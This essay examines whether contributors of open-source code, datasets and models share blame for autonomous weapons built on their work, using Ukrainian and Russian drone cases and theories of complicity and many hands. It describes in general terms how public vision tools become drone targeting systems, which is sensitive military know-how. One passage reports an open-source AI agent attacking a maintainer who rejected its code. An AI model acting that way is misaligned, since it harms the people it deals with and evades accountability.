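# The moral responsibility of library, dataset and model contributors for autonomous weapons built on their work

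## What is being asked of upstream contributors

Weapons that recognise and track targets often contain code, image collections and trained models that their makers published for anyone to use. Upstream contributors are the people who write, label, train or maintain these components. Others build on their work, usually without telling them. Many contributors had a different purpose in mind, such as sorting photographs or surveying crops. It is an open question in ethics whether they share the blame when an armed force uses the finished weapon wrongfully.

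In a hypothetical case, a volunteer works on an open-source object detector, a program that locates and names the things in a picture. Wildlife rangers complain that it misses small animals in blurred aerial footage, and she writes a patch that helps. Two years later, an attack drone hits a minibus and kills the family inside. Investigators find the detector, including her patch, on the drone's computer. A weapons firm had downloaded the code and trained the detector further on pictures of military vehicles, without ever contacting her.

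Most of this story is realistic. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews, describes engineers who build drone software from open-source computer vision frameworks and existing models to keep costs low on drones they expect to lose. Ukraine's defence ministry also focuses its image-analysis models on detecting small objects in poor footage, which is what the volunteer's patch improves. The developers of ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, have already seen their software used on Ukrainian attack drones.

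Does the volunteer share the blame for the deaths in the minibus? If not, does she still owe anyone something because of what others did with her work? Both questions are hard to answer, partly because "responsible" and "misuse" each have several meanings.

### Components and weapons

A library is reusable code that other programs use for a particular job, such as reading a video stream or drawing boxes round objects. A dataset is a collection of examples, often photographs that people have labelled to show what is in them. A pretrained model has already been trained on a general dataset and can, for example, tell a car from a tree. Others adapt it to their own task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller and more specific dataset. Libraries, datasets and models are general-purpose components if they have many uses and their makers did not design them for a weapon. The integrator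 is the person or firm that combines these components into a finished weapon.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and home in on them by itself. For example, a drone that chases down and attacks one truck its operator has marked on a screen is semi-autonomous. If the operator instead sends it to attack any truck it finds in a valley, it is autonomous, because the directive does not count a general class of targets as a specific target group. The software that recognises trucks may be the same in both cases.

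A contributor therefore cannot tell from her own component which kind of weapon it will serve. Sometimes even the finished weapon does not show which kind it is. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission alone, but the firm's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target.

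Most weapons in the field automate only part of an attack. CSIS found that in Ukraine, up to about the end of 2024, software recognised and tracked targets and steered the last stretch of flight, while people still decided whether to engage. It concluded that full autonomy had not yet reached that battlefield. Even partly automated drones were a small share of the total. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds.

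Reports of weapons that choose their own targets rest on disputed or partisan evidence. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) cites Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that one Russian attack drone searches for and selects targets by itself. Some analysts think the Turkish Kargu-2 did the same in Libya, but its manufacturer disputes this. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (March 2026) described such weapons as not yet in widespread development. If a contributor finds her work in a weapon today, a person most likely still chose the target, so one more human decision separates her work from the harm.

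The official definition may also change. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 tasked the Pentagon with rewriting the directive.

### Five senses of "responsible"

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, distinguishes three senses of responsibility with an example. A scientist drops a tube of poison in a laboratory and her colleagues die. If she stumbled because a fly got in her eye, she is causally responsible, since she played a part in causing the deaths. If she dropped the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, which here means that others may rightly blame her. Whether or not she drops the tube, she has a role responsibility, the duties that come with her job, such as checking the glass for cracks. Contributors also have to consider two other senses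 of responsibility, legal liability, which the chapter leaves aside, and forward-looking responsibility, a duty to prevent or repair harm from now on.

If the volunteer's patch helped the drone lock on to the minibus, she is causally responsible in the chapter's broad sense, and the rangers who asked for the patch may be too. Causal responsibility in this sense does not imply that she or they are to blame, just as it does not for the scientist who stumbles.

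If she were the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes go in, she would have a duty to review patches, deal with security reports, and perhaps document what the detector cannot do reliably, even if no weapon ever used the code. It is less clear how far these duties extend. The chapter holds that engineers have a duty to think in advance about the harm their products may do, and that developers of autonomous systems must think harder than most because nobody can fully predict what such systems will decide. Somebody who contributes a single patch probably does not take on the whole of that duty.

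Blame and legal liability can each exist without the other. Suppose messages on the project's forum lead a contributor to suspect that a militia is using her detector to hunt villagers, and she keeps answering its questions because she enjoys the attention. She may be gravely to blame even if no prosecutor could prove enough to convict her. Suppose instead that she sells a packaged version through a small company. Where the law makes sellers pay for defects regardless of fault, a court could order the company to compensate a victim for a bug that no reasonable test would have caught, even though she is not to blame for it.

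The maintainer can have forward-looking responsibility even if she is neither to blame nor liable. When the investigators publish, she learns something that few other people can act on. She may then have a duty to help them understand how the detector fails, or to warn the other maintainers, whether or not she did wrong two years earlier. Public arguments about developers often confuse this kind of responsibility with blame. When a critic asks what a project will do next, its developers reply "we only wrote a library", which is a defence against blame and doesn't answer the question.

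### What counts as misuse

Complicity is philosophers' term for responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrong, so it requires that the other person did something wrong. Someone who drives a friend to the bank is an accomplice only if the friend robs it. If the drone strike was permissible, the volunteer is not complicit, however much her patch helped. She could still be to blame for recklessness if she had given code to people she had reason to think murderous, but that blame would be for the risk she took, and she would deserve it even if they never fired a shot.

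So the first thing to settle is what was wrong with the strike, and "misuse" may refer to any of four things.

The narrowest wrong at issue is an unlawful strike. A commander breaks the law of armed conflict, for instance by aiming at civilians or by attacking a military target despite expecting civilian deaths out of proportion to the military gain. If the operators saw a family in a minibus and fired, the strike was of this kind, and the chief wrongdoers are easy to identify.

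A wider meaning includes any killing on the unjust side of a war, even when the victim is a soldier and the attack breaks no rule of combat. Just-war theorists disagree about whether such killing is wrong. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), held that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to fight, and that the leaders who start an aggressive war are responsible for the wrong of it. Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), argued that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause do wrong even when they kill only enemy soldiers. If McMahan is right, a detector that helps an invading army hit only tanks contributes to a wrong nearly every time it works. On Walzer's view, soldiers do no wrong by carrying out the same strikes, and any complicity on a contributor's part would be in the decision to go to war.

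Misuse may also mean a malfunction, as when the drone mistakes the minibus for an armoured car. The U.S. Department of Defense calls force against people or objects that nobody meant to target an "unintended engagement", and lists software coding errors, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure. Whether a resulting death is a wrong depends on the care people took. Someone was negligent if the integrator skipped tests, but the death may be a terrible accident with no wrongdoer if everyone took due care. The department's directive allows for such accidents, since it requires reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the mission still succeeds, and expressly does not require the lowest possible risk.

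In a malfunction, the volunteer's code contributes by working badly, possibly because of her own coding error, whereas a deliberate attack on civilians relies on it working well. Making the detector more accurate would lower the risk of a mistaken strike but also make the weapon more useful to someone who means to commit a crime with it.

People who believe that no machine should choose whom to kill regard any use of a contributor's work in autonomous weapons as misuse. A contributor who takes this view is making a moral claim, and cannot yet point to a general ban that the integrator has broken. The Congressional Research Service notes that American policy does not prohibit such weapons. On 4 September 2026, a United Nations expert group adopted by consensus a report with elements of a possible international instrument, but left the instrument's legal nature open. Stop Killer Robots (2026),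 a campaign for a treaty, had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. The contributor's objection also does not apply to most drones now in use, because a person still selects their targets.

Suppose the drone belongs to a country lawfully defending itself against invasion. The objection that the war is unjust no longer applies, but the others still do. A defending army can deliberately fire on a minibus, its drones can mistake one for an armoured car, and someone who rejects killing by machines will object whichever side launches them. Still, on most views an ordinary strike on an invading column, with an operator choosing the target, is not wrong, and a contributor to it may have helped to do some good. According to CSIS, Russian forces heavily outnumber Ukraine's military, which regards replacing soldiers with unmanned systems as a matter of survival.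 Volunteers there helped to label images for the defence ministry's own dataset. They can claim credit for that work because they knew what it was for and chose to do it, and for the same reason they would be open to blame if the cause were bad. The volunteer who wrote her patch for the rangers knew nothing of any weapon, so she can't claim credit if her detector helps to stop a tank.

Both sides in a war can also use the same general-purpose components. According to CSIS, Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer for running AI models, is used in the Vector reconnaissance drones that find targets for Ukrainian forces. Long War Journal reported that Ukrainian intelligence had identified a Jetson Orin module in the Russian V2U drone. An author whose library runs on both drones is helping both the invasion and the defence, so any judgement of her has to concern a particular use.

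### The conditions of blame

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the classical conditions of moral responsibility as causal involvement, autonomy and knowledge. With the wrong itself added, blame for a contribution requires four things:

- **A wrong.** Someone used the weapon impermissibly, or was negligent in building or using it.
- **A causal contribution.** The contributor's work played a part in bringing that wrong about.
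- **Knowledge.** She knew, or should have known, that her work might serve such a wrong.
- **Freedom to act otherwise.** She was able to weigh the reasons and decide for herself, and had a reasonable alternative to contributing.

People who did not know about a risk can still be to blame if they should have known. In the chapter's example, a driver who runs a red light and causes an accident is to blame even if she had never heard of the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it. Whether people who publish code have a comparable duty to find out where it goes depends on their role, and there is no settled custom on this. Some philosophers would add control over the outcome to the conditions for blame, and so argue that autonomous machines open a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm.

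The chapter names the programmer, the manufacturer and the user as causally involved, and treats the commander who deploys the weapon as the most obvious culprit. The volunteer is further removed from the strike than any of them. Nobody forced her to write the patch, so she clearly meets the condition of freedom, and if the strike on the minibus was a crime, it was clearly wrong. It remains disputed whether her patch made enough of a difference to count, and whether she should have foreseen its use in a weapon when all she had to go on was a ranger's complaint about seals.

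## How public code, data and models become part of a weapon

The volunteer's patch improves a detector, which is one part of a drone that recognises vehicles. The drone also depends on other people's software, pictures, labels and chips, and on the weapons firm's own work. This work falls roughly into eight stages, though their order varies and a firm can skip a stage or do it in-house.

| Stage | Who contributes | What they can see of later uses | What the integrator adds |
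|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | University and company researchers | Citations, including those in patents | Usually nothing, since the method comes ready-made in software |
| Software framework | Company engineers and volunteers | Download counts, bug reports, questions from users who choose to ask | A program of its own that calls the framework |
| General image dataset | Photographers, paid labellers, the researchers who organise them | Organisers see citations; photographers and labellers see almost nothing | Usually nothing, if it starts from a model that already learned from the dataset |
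| Pretrained detector | The company or research group that trained it | Downloads and paying customers | The choice of which detector to adapt |
| Labelling tool | Software developers | Little, if users run the tool on their own computers | Decisions about which objects to mark and what to call them |
| Fine-tuning on military images | The integrator, sometimes with a defence ministry | The military purpose | Pictures, labels and tests |
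| Onboard computer | A chipmaker and the firms that build boards around its chips | Direct customers, but often not the customers' customers | The work of making the detector run on a small machine |
| Weapon | The integrator and the armed force | The whole weapon, though not the names of everyone upstream | The airframe, the explosive and the rule for when to attack |

Contributors in the first five stages usually have an accountability horizon, a point beyond which they cannot see who uses a component or how.

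### Voron, a worked example

Oleksandr Shynkarenko, a 19-year-old Ukrainian with almost no machine learning experience, made Voron ("Raven") to find military targets in drone footage. The system is small enough to examine part by part. The details come from Shynkarenko through Root-Nation's *How 19-Year-Old Ukrainian Is Developing Computer Vision System for FPV Drones*, and the outlet's editors do not vouch for them.

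His main tools were public. He prepared the video with OpenCV, an image-processing library that Intel started in 1999, and marked the targets with CVAT, a program for drawing labelled boxes on pictures. He chose Ultralytics YOLO as the detector, from a family of programs that find objects fast enough for live video. The family began with a research paper whose first author was Joseph Redmon, but the version Shynkarenko used came from the company Ultralytics. That version runs on PyTorch, a framework that began at Facebook. Root-Nation's account of his tools does not mention PyTorch, and he may never have had to think about it.

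A detector of this kind contains millions of numbers called weights. In training, it predicts where the objects in a labelled picture are. A program then measures how far the predictions are from the labels and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over many thousands of pictures, the detector gets better at picking out edges, then wheels and windows, then whole cars. Fine-tuning starts from those weights instead of random ones, so a developer needs far fewer pictures of the new objects. The original pictures affect the weights but aren't stored in the finished model.

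Ultralytics offers its detectors with weights trained on COCO, a general image dataset. Lin, Maire and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014) collected its 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes using the photo-sharing site Flickr, and crowd workers spent over 70,000 hours labelling them. The categories include people, cars, buses and trucks, but not tanks. Root-Nation does not report whether Shynkarenko started from these weights. If he did, people whose Flickr photos are in COCO contributed very slightly to Voron and have almost no way of finding out.

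Shynkarenko supplied the military pictures and their labels. He filmed some of the footage and took the rest from open sources, then cut it into frames and labelled them by drawing boxes, checking every frame twice. He trained an early version of the model on 2,100 images, and it often missed targets. The later version used 13,890 images. He says the labelling took two weeks, which would mean about a thousand images a day. Training the later version took just over seven hours on a free Google computing service. He wrote none of the code from scratch and learned most of what he needed from AI assistants.

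The later version scored 0.794 on a standard measure called mAP@50. Root-Nation takes this to mean that Voron correctly identifies about 80% of objects, but the measure is not a share of objects found. It counts a detection as correct if the detector names the right category and the area that its box shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Precision, *P*, is the share of detections that are correct. Recall, *R*, is the share of real objects that the detector finds. If the detector reports only what it is surest of, precision is high and recall is low, and if it reports every faint resemblance, the reverse holds. For each category, average precision sums up this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall:

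AP = ∫₀¹ *P*(*R*) d*R*

Voron's score is the mean over its five categories:

mAP = (AP₁ + AP₂ + AP₃ + AP₄ + AP₅) / 5 = 0.794

A detector could average 0.794 and still do badly on one category, for example by scoring 0.9 on four categories and 0.37 on the fifth. The score also comes out too high if neighbouring frames from one video are split between training and testing, because they look much alike. Root-Nation does not report how Shynkarenko divided his pictures. He had tried Voron only on recorded video, never on a drone in flight.

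Voron's ability to spot an armoured vehicle comes from both the upstream contributors, who supplied a detector that can learn to find many kinds of object, and Shynkarenko, who supplied the examples of what to find. Comparing his two versions does not show how much each side contributed, because the later one used both a larger YOLO model and more than six times as many pictures. To separate the two contributions, he could run the unmodified detector on the same footage, or train it again from random weights, and compare the scores.

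Some features of a weapon clearly come from the integrator alone. Shynkarenko chose Voron's categories: person, armoured vehicle, light military vehicle, drone, and a single category for other vehicles, both civilian and military. He wants Voron to pick out only military targets, but with these labels it cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, or a family's minibus from an army's. If a drone carrying Voron hit the wrong minibus for this reason, the flaw would lie in his labels and not in anything contributed upstream. A patch like the volunteer's is different because better detection of small, blurred objects helps with every category the integrator chooses.

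Shynkarenko plans to keep the model private and share it only with the Ukrainian military, under non-disclosure agreements. He would then know who uses Voron, while the developers of OpenCV do not know who uses their library.

### From detector to drone

Voron is still well short of a weapon, but CSIS describes a Ukrainian firm, ZIR System, that has gone further. It trained a detector on what CSIS calls open-source data and put it on a module about the size of a bar of soap, with a camera and a computer. The detector recognises tanks, artillery and infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans. The firm uses ArduPilot to make a drone fly missions without a radio link. Even with free software, fitting the kit to a new type of drone can take the firm from several weeks to a month, because each type needs manual adjustment.

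Recognising a target is only one of the jobs the software does. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian firm, sells a module for about $50 to $100 that takes over once the pilot has picked a target. One algorithm follows the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the target's outline. An author whose code does one of these jobs has contributed little to the others.

Sometimes the upstream contributor and the integrator are the same company. The American drone maker Skydio first wrote its tracking software for consumer drones that followed athletes. It later adapted the software for military use itself, so unlike a volunteer contributor, it could see every step of the change. Skydio has shipped about a thousand reconnaissance drones to Ukraine.

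Cheap civilian computers are now good enough for the onboard stage. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian-language investigation of Russia's long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, reports that simpler tasks need a computer about as powerful as a Raspberry Pi, which is the size of a credit card. Such a computer can navigate by matching camera images to stored pictures of the ground, or keep a drone on a target that an operator has chosen. Finding and classifying targets takes a more powerful computer, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin.

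Weapons guided by image matching are older than any of the public tools in Voron. American Tomahawk cruise missiles used the method in the 1980s, and the control unit that processes such images on Russia's Kh-101 missile weighs about 20 kilograms. Public components help make this guidance cheap enough for a drone that its owner expects to lose. According to the investigation, an attacker who launches enough drones can tolerate an error rate of 25%, so a careless army may still use a detector that others would reject as too crude.

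### How much of this goes on

The best evidence that weapon makers use public vision software comes from CSIS's interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. CSIS reports that firms value the low cost, quick prototyping, regular updates and access to research from around the world, but it does not name the vision libraries they use. In the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), an expert from the Wadhwani AI Center likewise traces Ukraine's military AI to the commercial sector, open source and available technologies, and warns that these are reaching their "glass ceilings". The center is part of CSIS, so the two accounts are not independent.

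Counts of AI-enabled drones are harder to interpret. The 10,000 that Ukraine began buying in 2024 were about 0.5% of that year's drone output. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side was yet using such drones at scale. By 2026, according to *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, Ukrainian units were striking targets with more than 70 different systems that use AI and computer vision, and over 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants every front-line drone to have these capabilities, with a human operator making the final decision on each target.

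These figures can't be used to measure growth, because the 2024 figure counts drones and the 2026 figure counts types of system, each of which might exist in dozens of copies or tens of thousands. Neither figure separates systems that contain public components from those that don't. It is fair to conclude that Ukrainian firms commonly use public vision software, but nobody has published the proportion of weapons that depend on it.

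### What the V2U's parts reveal

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published what it had found inside Russia's V2U attack drone. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* lists the parts. Most are Chinese, including the motor and the Leetop A203 minicomputer that holds the Jetson Orin module. The camera's sensor comes from Sony in Japan. The list includes the names of the hardware makers but no software library, dataset or model.

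Even the V2U's ability to choose targets is partly an inference. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency as calling the drone's ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" its key feature. War & Sanctions, the Ukrainian portal that hosts the analysis, uses the more cautious wording "automatic targeting possible", according to the version reproduced by SMG Conferences, a conference organiser.

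Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* explains that a camera and a Jetson can run a model that finds and attacks targets if someone has trained it well, but that it is not clear what the V2U's developers have trained it to attack. Armoured vehicles and howitzers look like little else on a battlefield, but soldiers near the front often travel in civilian cars, which a detector could hardly tell from other people's cars without seeing uniformed soldiers get in. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, reported that on 24 May 2025 seven V2Us circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived towards cars and people in its market. It is not clear from his report whether the software mistook the cars for military ones, picked out any car it saw, or was not choosing the targets at all, since an operator can also fly the V2U by hand.

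A Jetson can run public detectors or software that a state laboratory wrote in secret, so the chip shows only that the V2U could contain a public detector. To learn more, investigators would need the files on the drone's computer, which its makers may have encrypted. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers encrypt their own onboard software because an enemy can copy captured hardware within weeks. No published analysis of the V2U reports a discovery like that of the volunteer's patch in the hypothetical case.

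Later reports suggest that Russia has moved on from the V2U to other drones. TechRadar describes the wreck of a Russian Molniya drone that carried only a camera and a computer, with no visible control antenna. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said Russia was using the V2U to train its neural network. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, reports that on 6 July 2026 a drone with no connection to its operator chose its own targets in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, and that it may be the first Russian drone to have done so. If that account is right, the last human decision before those deaths was to launch the drone.

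### Battlefield data

If Beskrestnov is right, Russia is building a supply of military pictures from its own attacks. Ukraine already has such a supply in Avengers Labs, a defence ministry platform where arms firms can train models. It holds 5 million labelled battlefield frames, about 360 times as many as Shynkarenko had. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, and most come from the army's battle-management system, which keeps adding more. A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, specialises in aerial targets, and more than 100 companies have access to it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* says that no private company could assemble a collection like the Avengers one alone. It also reports that a system trained on the Avengers data analyses over 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects about 70% of enemy targets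 in them.

The ministry's pictures are also better suited to the task. According to CSIS, the Avengers team keeps a separate set for testing, in which a given tank may appear in different colours, in a bush or under an anti-drone net. The team found that small models specialised in footage from particular drones were much more accurate than one general model. A public dataset's photograph of a truck is of limited help in running such tests or training such models.

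Data of this kind reduces a weapon maker's dependence on public pictures of military vehicles. The firm still needs software that can learn from the frames, which public frameworks provide for free. It may also need the older public pictures, because the ministry offers its data for fine-tuning as well as for training, and a firm that fine-tunes must start from an existing model. If that model was trained on COCO, the detector still depends on the work of COCO's photographers and crowd workers. It is independent of their work only if the firm trains it from random weights or starts from a model that was never trained on public pictures.

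The ministry also knows who uses its data. Firms from partner countries can apply too, but every applicant must show that it has no ties to Russia, does no business there or in occupied territory, and is not under sanctions. Few makers of public datasets vet their users this way.

### Papers, patents and company ties

Outsiders can trace how research papers are used through the patents that cite them. In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (*Nature*, 2025), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues examined more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer-vision conference and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. They closely read and hand-coded only a much smaller sample, in which 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, for example by detecting faces or bodies.

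The study is good evidence that computer-vision researchers routinely work on detecting and tracking people and that inventors of surveillance technology build on the results, but not that weapon makers use them. A patent's owner may never build the invention, and the patent may cite a paper only as earlier work on the same problem. Most surveillance systems are not weapons. The study's coding would also miss many weapons, since a detector that looks only for tanks extracts no data about people.

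Other patents are more closely related to weapons. The Molfar investigation identifies Dmitry Gavrilov, a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, who spoke in 2022 about drone cameras and navigation without GPS. His name later appeared on patents for recognising military equipment automatically and for guiding aircraft. The patents do not prove that any weapon uses his methods, but he almost certainly knew of the military purpose. No similar evidence links researchers who write a general paper on object detection to a drone.

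In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) studied how organisations depend on one another. Starting from 36 developers of large AI models, they collected more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and similar documents, and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds or works with whom. Among 3,677 companies, the best-connected tenth held about 80% of the ties. The share was about 85% for ties involving models, slightly higher for chips and computing power, and 71% for data. The U.S. military was among the actors furthest downstream, meaning it mostly receives AI products and seldom supplies them.

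Cen and colleagues counted publicly reported ties between organisations, month by month. They did not measure how many products contain a given library, dataset or detector, so their figures do not prove that AI weapons depend on a handful of components. Their search also began with makers of large general-purpose models, so it covers small drone firms and their vision software poorly. A company that downloads a free library signs no contract and issues no press release, so its use of the library is unlikely to appear in public reports. The volunteer's detector could be on thousands of drones without appearing in this map.

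## The problem of many hands in software supply chains

Thousands of people could have contributed to the drone strike on the minibus, including the operator, the weapons firm's staff, the detector's maintainers, the volunteer, and perhaps crowd workers who outlined buses in photographs. Most of them could truthfully say that their part was small or innocent. Philosophers call it the problem of many hands when a group causes a harm but no single member seems to meet the conditions for responsibility.

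### From public officials to programmers

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the problem in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole institution. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He proposed judging each official personally, by asking whether she helped cause the outcome and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

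Fewer people escape this test than one might expect. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson argued that ignorance is no excuse if it is deliberate or negligent. An oil executive cannot plead ignorance if he should have known that crews under pressure to finish quickly tend to cut corners, even if he did not foresee that a particular crew would skip a particular procedure. Thompson also rejected the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing, because it would clear every official in turn. Still, he accepted that the damage from an oil spill or a financial crash can be far greater than the individuals' mistakes, added together, would account for.

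Thompson proposes making named people responsible for the design of the organisation. They would look for procedures that could lead to disaster and get them changed. If they neglected this, it would be clear whom to blame for the next disaster. These overseers need to be independent and to know the organisation from the inside, and Thompson admits that this combination is hard to achieve.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she co-wrote, repeats her earlier observation that the most obvious causes of a mishap often "do not converge with its locus of decision making". In the minibus case, the most obvious cause might be that the software mislabelled a vehicle, but the decision that mattered may have come months earlier, when somebody chose categories as broad as Voron's. Machine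 learning adds more decisions of this kind. Developers often train many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on some measure, such as average accuracy, so whoever chose the measure contributes to the errors that the average doesn't show.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability, one of which is many hands. Another is bugs, because people treat errors as a normal part of software and so as nobody's fault. A third is blaming the computer, as an army spokesman would if he said that the algorithm had misidentified the vehicle. The fourth is ownership without liability. According to *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023), software vendors in the 1990s often demanded property rights in their products while denying accountability for them as far as they could. That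 criticism fits a company that sells a detector better than it fits a volunteer who contributes a patch. The patch probably comes without a warranty too, but the volunteer earns nothing from it and has no say over who runs it.

Nguyen and colleagues think the word "barrier" is too hopeful, because some arrangements make accountability impossible until the arrangement itself changes. Their example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One copy of it attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The person running that copy may well be to blame, but nobody could identify them to ask for an explanation.

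### When no member meets every condition

A harder problem arises when no individual is to blame. In *Moral responsibility and the problem of many hands* (2015), van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart reserve the term "problem of many hands" for cases where we can reasonably hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of its members responsible (definition quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book). If somebody at the weapons firm hid a failed test and investigators cannot work out who, the case does not fit this definition, because one member is to blame.

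Suppose three people work for a small drone firm, and one of its drones mistakes a minibus for an armoured car and kills the passengers. Nadia labelled the training pictures from home and put every van into one category. The founder had told her in writing that the detector would count traffic, which was true at the time, and she has never heard of the firm's new military work. Tomas is a conscript whom the army sent to test the detector. He found that it confused minibuses with armoured cars and recorded this in the test log. By law, he would have gone to prison if he had refused to run the test or told anyone else the result. Ilse wrote the tracking software. She knew it sometimes jumped from one vehicle to another and did not bother to fix it, but the operators had switched it off on the day of the strike.

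None of the three decided to release the detector. The firm's computers automatically release a new version when its average score is high enough, whatever the test log contains. The founder set that rule when the firm made only mapping drones, and he died before he could replace it.

| | Helped to cause the deaths | Knew of a danger, or should have | Could reasonably have acted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
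| Nadia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tomas | Yes, his test triggered the release | Yes | No |
| Ilse | No | Yes, but in her own software | Yes |
| The firm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ilse is to blame for her carelessness, but not for these deaths. But the firm seems to meet every condition. It supplied the detector, its own tester had recorded the danger, and it could have required someone to read the log.

The case is contrived because it has to rule out negligence. In a real firm, somebody would have accepted the military contract without changing the release rule, or kept shipping drones after the founder's death. By Thompson's standard, that person should have known better. The strict problem of many hands may therefore be rarer than it looks. An investigator who finds nobody to blame should check again for someone who should have asked questions.

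Some philosophers doubt that the strict problem can arise. In *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019), Kirk Ludwig rejects the view that a group can be morally responsible for a harm when none of its members is, and explains collective responsibility through what individuals do. On this view, if no individual at the firm is to blame, neither is the firm. The dispute matters less in practice because, as Thompson points out, a court can fine an organisation without deciding whether it is a moral agent.

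### How a responsibility gap differs

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he argued that manufacturers are traditionally responsible for defects in their products, but an autonomous algorithm can behave in ways its manufacturer can neither foresee nor control. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime for a soldier, it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who could not predict its choice, or the commander, who did not make it. He also argued that no one can meaningfully punish a machine. He concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

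A responsibility gap comes from the machine's unpredictability, whereas the problem of many hands comes from the number of people involved. The three-person firm has the problem of many hands but no responsibility gap, because its detector did exactly what Tomas's tests had shown it would do. The problem also arose among Thompson's officials without any computer. Conversely, an engineer might write, train, test and launch a weapon by herself. It goes on learning in the field, and after months without a mistake it begins to attack ambulances, for reasons that no test could have revealed. Only one person is involved, but if Matthias and Sparrow are right, there is a responsibility gap. A critic could reply that she is to blame because she knew she was launching a weapon she could not predict.

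One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether the people involved would have seen the danger if they had shared what they knew. Nadia, Tomas and Ilse would have, but the lone engineer had nobody to ask. The firm therefore needs a better way to pass on warnings, while the engineer needs to restrict what her weapon can do or not launch it.

Both problems can affect the same strike. Voron's weights stay fixed after training unless its developer trains it again, so it does not change in flight. But nobody can list in advance every picture it will get wrong, and when several people test a detector, each may see only some of its failures. *Diffused responsibility*, a paper on AI that helps doctors make decisions, treats responsibility gaps as the result of managing shared responsibility badly, not as an inevitable result of the technology. If this is also true of weapons, some apparent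 gaps arise because a warning never reached the right person. That would not explain the lone engineer's case, where there was no warning to pass on.

### A chain of strangers

Unlike Nadia, Tomas and Ilse, who work for the same firm, the people whose code, pictures and labels end up on a drone usually share no employer, organization or plan. Thompson's remedy is hard to apply to them because nobody has the authority to appoint an overseer for the whole chain.

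Cobbe and colleagues argue that work on accountability has concentrated too much on single organisations. The participants in a supply chain may not know of one another and may never have decided to work together. Each can usually see whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but little further. This limit is called the accountability horizon. A supplier cannot judge the risks of uses it has never heard of, and a customer cannot judge a model properly without knowing how the supplier trained and tested it. Faults still spread down the chain. If a detector is poor at recognising one kind of object, products that rely on it will be too. Testing each part separately may not show how the parts behave together.

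These arguments are mainly about AI services that run on the provider's own computers. The provider has an account for each customer and can ask what the customer wants the service for, monitor use to some extent and cut off access. A volunteer whose code anyone can download can do none of these things, and she may see only one step along the supply chain. She therefore has less knowledge and less control than the companies that Cobbe and colleagues mostly discuss. Cobbe and colleagues also do not hold every participant equally responsible, or responsible for the whole chain, and they accept that some supporting services make no meaningful difference to the outcome.

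Even if few people in the chain behind the drone are individually responsible, the chain as a whole is not collectively responsible by the demanding test that Giubilini and Levy (2018) set in *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* A group passes only if it has an identity, intentions and actions of its own, and has them because of what its members intend and do. They argue that this requires joint action, as when a gang plans and carries out a robbery together. In the drone's case, the volunteer meant to help some rangers, the crowd workers meant to earn money, and only the weapons firm meant to build a weapon. Strangers can cause something together without deciding anything as a group, as drivers do when they cause a traffic jam.

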